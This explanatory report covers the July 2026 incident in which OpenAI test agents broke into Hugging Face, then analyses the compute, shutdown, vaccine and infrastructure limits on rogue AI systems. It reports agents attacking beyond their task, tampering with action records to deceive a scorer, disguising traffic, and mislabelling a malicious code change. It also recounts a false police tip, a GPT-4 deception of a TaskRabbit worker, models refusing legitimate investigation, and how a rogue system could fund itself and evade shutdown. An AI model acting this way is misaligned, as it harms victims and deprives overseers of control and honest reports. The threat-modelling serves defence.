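The rest of the recovery was conventional. Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. Lee says it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because leftover code from the test looked just like real malware. Completing the analysis in hours doesn't shorten that work much.

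### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face had first given the analysis to leading commercial models, which Forlini (2026) identifies in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the team had to show them real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

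The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a company under attack can't rely on tools that might refuse to examine malicious code or flag its account. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones will do. Although Hugging Face's business depends on open models, the company was more cautious than Sacks, saying in its disclosure that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

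The attack is evidence for keeping some safeguards. OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses in its public products. In these early experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that such safeguards might have prevented the attack, even though other safeguards obstructed a defender in the same incident. A filter that judges a request by its content will block an investigator who pastes in malicious code, but instructions to stay within a task don't have to.

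METR's investigators also ran into refusals. When they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records, its hacking filters interfered until OpenAI switched them off, a step Wijk and colleagues call crucial to their work. The investigators were working at OpenAI's offices, with the company's help. When Hugging Face needed a model, it didn't yet know that OpenAI was involved, and OpenAI added it to a trusted-access programme only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

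Hugging Face and Lee advise other organisations to choose and test an open-weight model before they need one. This advice helps only organisations that can run such a model or have a supplier who can. Lee doesn't consider an exemption from a commercial provider an adequate fallback.

### A month-old model against an unreleased one

The defenders' main analysis tool, GLM-5.2, was 25 days old when the agents got into Hugging Face. In hacking ability, it was about five months behind the best released models. At the recent doubling time, that lag means the best released models could complete hacking tasks about 2.6 times as long as GLM-5.2 could. The attackers' prototype was further ahead still, since it was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also a new model.

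GLM-5.2, the weaker model, was good enough because its task was easier. It had to read and decode an existing record, while the agents had to discover a way into systems they had never seen. The team could also compare its findings with Hugging Face's own logs. The defenders controlled their own network, so they could end the intrusion by cutting off access, which doesn't take a frontier model.

None of this stopped the agents from getting in. Hugging Face says a capable human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, which included long-lived credentials and accounts with too much access, but that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." The agents' advantage was the number of things they could try. Most of their 17,600 actions failed, but they needed only one path that worked, and the failures helped to hide it.

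Comparable AI might have helped more before the attack than during it. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to attack their systems and find such weaknesses first. The July incident tested detection and recovery rather than that kind of defence. In detection and recovery, a defender can succeed with a worse model as long as it notices the attack in time.

Lee suggests filling a network with fake credentials and servers, another defence that needs no frontier model. Agents can't easily tell the fakes from real ones, and employees have no reason to touch them, so any contact is a strong sign of an attack. An attacker that tries everything would often set off these traps.

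### An unusual attacker and an unusual victim

Hugging Face might have done much worse against agents that were trying to hide from people. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so in small tests. But whenever they gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI also found little sign that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. They still disguised some of their traffic, and one submitted a malicious change to private code under a harmless description.

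The agents also avoided doing damage. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they sent it as a dry run, which simulates the action without carrying it out. The agents had administrator-level access for about 33 hours before Hugging Face cut them off, which would have given an attacker ample time to delete data or hold it to ransom.

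The attack was already fading by then. A large share of the agents, including every main coordinator that METR identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July. The investigators don't know why. The number of actions against Hugging Face fell by about half from Saturday to Sunday and by more than two-thirds on Monday, although Monday's count covers only part of the day. Hugging Face's response therefore doesn't fully explain the outcome, and a rogue system with its own computers might not have lost its coordinators halfway through.

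Hugging Face was also an unusual victim. It employs AI engineers, was already using AI to sort its alerts before the attack, and had the hardware to run a large model at short notice. Few hospitals or water companies have any of these.

For a week after cutting the agents off, Hugging Face didn't know whose they were. It thought they might be running on a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or on an open-weight one. Delangue believed his team had caught the attack before the humans behind it got involved, but there were none. The mistake did little harm, because the emergency work is the same whether an attacking system is misaligned or misused. But someone had to tell OpenAI before the agents could be stopped at their source, because OpenAI hadn't realised its agents were attacking anyone.

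### How long it took others to notice

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test. Staff investigated, and those on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for handling such incidents didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other.

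OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its role in the attack only because agents were also attacking OpenAI's systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.

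OpenAI warned Hugging Face that day, nine days after the break-in. If Hugging Face had relied on that warning, the agents could have stayed in its systems more than three times as long. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

Other affected organisations waited longer to be notified. The agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services, and on 28 July OpenAI said it was still notifying service owners.

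Two smaller incidents took months to come to light. In one, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

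In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026) cover the case.

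Neither incident seems to have done much harm, which may be partly why they took so long to surface. But a false tip is one message among many, while the agents at Hugging Face took thousands of actions in a weekend. A rogue system that acted rarely and looked ordinary could be harder to catch than the 700 agents were, even if it ran on a weaker model. Defenders can't start repairs until someone notices the attack, so detecting it two months late would add two months to the exposure window, however fast their AI could analyse it afterwards.

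## How do compute, factories and laboratories limit each side?

A rogue system that is months ahead in software still needs chips, electricity, money, and people or machines to do physical work. Defenders have physical limits too. AI can help design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test it, make it and deliver it. Some power station equipment will outlast many generations of AI models.

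### What a rogue system has to obtain

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024) considered how AI agents outside anyone's control might earn money, acquire chips and run more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. The agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the market for email fraud in which scammers pose as colleagues or suppliers and ask for payment. They might also avoid being shut down by spreading across many small, hidden groups of chips.

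In 2025, AISI's *RepliBench* found that models could rent cloud computers and copy a model's parameters out of weakly protected systems, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's chips, so they never had to pay for their own. Capable models have become much easier to get since 2024, because anyone can download GLM-5.3.

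The money METR described would rent quite a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Judging by its totals at the start and end of that year, OpenAI had on average the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. That comes to about $15,000 per chip for the year, or $150 million for 10,000 chips. Rental prices then rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, which would bring the price of 10,000 chips to about $200 million a year. A rogue system would probably get worse terms than OpenAI, and would also have to launder the money and get past the provider's checks.

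Owning the chips is harder. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. At the same ratios, 10,000 H100s would cost $500 million and need 16 megawatts, about as much electricity as 12,000 American homes use. A site that size would be hard to hide because it needs a grid connection, cooling and staff.

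Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If those companies checked their customers carefully, they could shut a rogue system out of most of the supply, but not all of it. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, six times the cost of the 10,000-chip site. The smugglers' buyers presumably had buildings and power ready, which a rogue system would have to arrange for itself.

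A rogue system could pay people to work for it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which the model, with some help from researchers, got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots by claiming to have a vision impairment. But anyone the system hired could become suspicious and report it, and a chip site would need workers for years rather than the minutes it takes to solve a puzzle.

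AI chips generally last several years, so a system that wrecked the human economy would eventually run out of working chips unless it had machines that could run mines, chip factories and power stations. Until such machines exist, a rogue system that needs to keep running has a reason to leave much of the economy working.

### Ten thousand chips against one per cent

Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025 if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. A rogue system with 10,000 H100s would have had 0.06 per cent of the larger total.

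Suppose defenders devote 1 per cent of the world's computing to stopping it. To do as much work as they do, the rogue system needs an efficiency lead of

E = 0.01 × W / C

where W is the world's computing power, C is the rogue system's, and E is how many times more work it gets from each unit of computing. With 16 million H100s in the world, the defenders have 160,000 and E is 16.

The answer depends on the date and the type of chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s. The table's last two rows assume that world capacity tripled in 2026, as it did in 2025 and as Epoch AI expected in May.

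| World capacity in H100s | The rogue system's 10,000 chips | Its share | Efficiency lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million (end of 2025) | H100 | 0.08% | 12 |
| 16 million (end of 2025) | H100 | 0.06% | 16 |
| 16 million (end of 2025) | TPUv7 | 0.14% | 7 |
| 48 million (end of 2026) | H100 | 0.02% | 48 |
| 48 million (end of 2026) | TPUv7 | 0.05% | 21 |

A rogue system that can't add chips falls behind quickly. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

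Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a 16-fold lead would take 5 to 15 months of progress. Open models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so a rogue frontier system could conceivably have such a lead over defenders who use them, but only if the fastest rates apply. Even this overstates the rogue system's lead, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder, and neither helps the system get more work out of the chips it already has.

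The 1 per cent is a modest demand on defenders. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI alone used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and less than a tenth of that would have supplied the whole amount. A misaligned system inside the laboratory could therefore be much more dangerous than one outside. If it gained control of a tenth of OpenAI's chips, it would have more computing than these defenders without buying any.

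More chips also don't guarantee that defenders win. Chips determine how much work each side can do, but if the rogue system can find a kind of flaw that the defenders' model never finds, 16 times as many attempts won't help the defenders.

A small share of the world's chips can still run a lot of agents. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that chips produced through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Because agents work around the clock, that would take about 33 to 167 million of them. If sales keep growing at the recent rate, the chips sold from 2025 to 2027 will equal about 130 million H100s. By this very rough estimate, 10,000 H100s could run between 2,500 and 13,000 agents at once, compared with the roughly 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

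Smaller models could let a rogue system do more with the chips it has. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that capable models are shrinking, which would make limits on large data centres less effective against a rogue system. The system could run its agents on thousands of private machines, though slow connections between them would make it hard to train a better successor.

### Could anyone switch it off?

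Defenders could cut the power to a rogue system in a single data centre. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse case, in which the system has spread around the world and threatens human survival. He looks only at measures that the United States could take quickly by itself and that could have global reach.

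The most drastic option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so many data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

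Defenders could also try to shut down the internet. They could disable the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Withdrawing the routes that carry traffic between networks would be more disruptive, but would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States.

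Physically disconnecting the internet is harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but the rest would take other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue system. People would then have to remove it from every infected machine while hospitals, banks and emergency services had no internet.

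The remaining option is to release defensive software. One type would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another would find and delete the rogue system's copies. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more promising but highly speculative, since a program autonomous enough to beat the rogue system might also escape human control. The defenders' tool would have one clear advantage, which the calculation above measures. Defenders could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to find computing power on hacked devices.

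Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and agreeing joint plans beforehand. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre, so his pessimism doesn't extend to every rogue system. Local measures work best when defenders know where the system is. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior American officials found they first needed to know who was behind the attack. Hugging Face took a week to learn who was behind the July attack.

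### Designing a vaccine is the quick part

Biological defence has physical limits of a different kind. The dates of the first COVID-19 vaccines show where the time went.

| Event | Date | Days from publication of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan's health authority announces a cluster of pneumonia cases | 31 December 2019 | −11 |
| Scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design | 13 January | 2 |
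| A volunteer receives the first dose of Moderna's vaccine | 16 March | 65 |
| Moderna and Pfizer begin their large trials | 27 July | 198 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 9 November | 303 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine | 2 December | 326 |
| A patient in Britain gets the first dose outside a trial | 8 December | 332 |

People were already falling ill in Wuhan some weeks before the announcement. Routine genetic sequencing of sewage or of samples from hospital patients might detect a new disease earlier, and AI could help pick out unfamiliar sequences, but only if someone is collecting samples in the right place.

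Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only two days out of 326. The design was quick because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. AI could save far more time on a virus that nobody had studied.

Pfizer's large trial of its Covid-19 vaccine took 105 days to produce its first result. Volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and researchers counted infections only from a week after the second dose, so no volunteer could contribute to the main result for four weeks. The researchers then had to wait for enough of the more than 43,000 volunteers to catch the disease, and their first analysis used 94 cases. If the virus had been spreading half as fast, collecting those cases would have taken about twice as long, however good the software.

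Governments paid companies to start producing COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Pfizer still made only about half of the 100 million doses it had planned for 2020, partly because it could not get enough raw materials.

**Delivery.** At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, set a goal of having a vaccine ready for first authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The G7 governments endorsed it that year. Pfizer's large trial alone took longer than that, so the plan is to do much of the work before an outbreak, by developing and testing prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic and keeping factories and trial sites ready. When a new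 virus from one of these families appears, researchers adapt the prototype and regulators can rely on the earlier trial results.

On 30 June 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to update their COVID-19 boosters for new variants. It authorised the new boosters 62 days later, relying largely on animal data and on human trials of earlier versions. But the vaccines and the factories already existed, and a vaccine against a virus from an unfamiliar family would still need the longer process.

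Without that preparation, testing a drug can take far longer than designing it. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and says it went from choosing a biological target to a candidate drug in about 18 months. The first volunteer took the drug in late 2021. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the company announced that its Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval, had started on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Testing in people would then have taken eight or nine years, at least five times as long as the design.

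A pandemic vaccine can move faster than a drug for lung scarring, which progresses so slowly that researchers have to follow patients for a long time to see a difference. In an outbreak, regulators also review results as they arrive, and companies run several steps at once. But both cases support the conclusion that AI shortens design, which was already the short step for COVID-19 vaccines, and does much less to shorten the steps that depend on how quickly human bodies respond.

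### The attacker needs a laboratory too

A biological attack also requires physical work. A malicious user would have to obtain materials and equipment, do skilled laboratory work and test the result. A misaligned AI would have to do all this through people or machines, and a supplier or laboratory worker might notice something wrong. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths. Better advice from AI could help such groups avoid some of the mistakes that hold them back, but they would still have to do the laboratory work.

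These limits burden the attacker less than the limits on vaccines burden defenders. The attacker doesn't have to show that anything is safe, satisfy a regulator or make billions of doses. It can also do its slow work in secret, while defenders can't start on a vaccine for that particular disease until they detect it. If an attacker took two years to prepare (an invented figure) and defenders then needed 326 days to respond, they would still go almost a year without a vaccine. Physical limits on the attacker therefore make attacks rarer and give police more time to stop them, but they don't shorten the response to an attack that succeeds.

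### Defences that work on an unknown disease

Protective equipment and clean air can work before anyone has identified the disease, and together they can shrink an outbreak that would keep growing with either alone. As an invented example, suppose each infected person would infect three others. The outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. If half the population wears respirators that block 90 per cent of infections, the average falls to 3 × 0.55 = 1.65, and the outbreak keeps growing. If filters, ventilation or germ-killing ultraviolet light halve transmission instead, the average is 1.5, which is still too high. With both, it is about 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. Air cleaning would do little, however, against a disease that spreads by touch.

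None of this needs advanced AI, but people have to make and install the equipment in advance. In March 2020 American officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require up to 3.5 billion masks in a year. The national stockpile had about 12 million N95 respirators and 30 million surgical masks, just over 1 per cent of that. Factories couldn't make up the difference quickly, because every country wanted masks at once. Reusable respirators would make a stockpile last longer, since each can replace many disposable masks.

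Companies that make synthetic DNA can also screen orders by checking the customer and whether the sequence resembles something dangerous. Screening works earlier than a vaccine because it can stop attackers while they are still gathering materials. Many companies screen voluntarily, but an attacker they refuse can look for a less careful supplier, so the protection has gaps unless the law requires every company to screen. Companies also have to keep updating their screening software as AI gets better at designing new sequences.

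### Control equipment that stays for decades

Power stations, waterworks and factories use industrial control equipment to open valves, start pumps and switch circuits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimates that this equipment lasts about 10 to 15 years, compared with 3 to 5 years for ordinary office computers (*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, 2023). Some control equipment stays in use much longer because replacing it can mean shutting down and retesting the whole plant.

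If controllers last 15 years and operators replace an equal number each year, a safer model that goes on sale today would replace 7 per cent of the old ones in a year and a third in five years. It would replace 4 per cent in seven months, the top of the range for the open-release lag in hacking. AI might find every weak controller in the country in a week, but engineers would still have to visit each site.

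Operators can sometimes protect existing equipment instead of waiting to replace it. They can disconnect a controller from the internet, let it send data but not receive commands, or add mechanical devices such as pressure relief valves, which software can't override. They can also keep the ability to run equipment by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and restored it manually within hours, although the attackers had ruined some communications equipment. A newer grid without manual switches, or without enough staff to use them, might have taken longer to recover.

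Physical damage would take much longer to repair. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported in 2024 that large power transformers took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive after a utility ordered them. A utility with a compatible spare can start installing it straight away instead of waiting for a new one.
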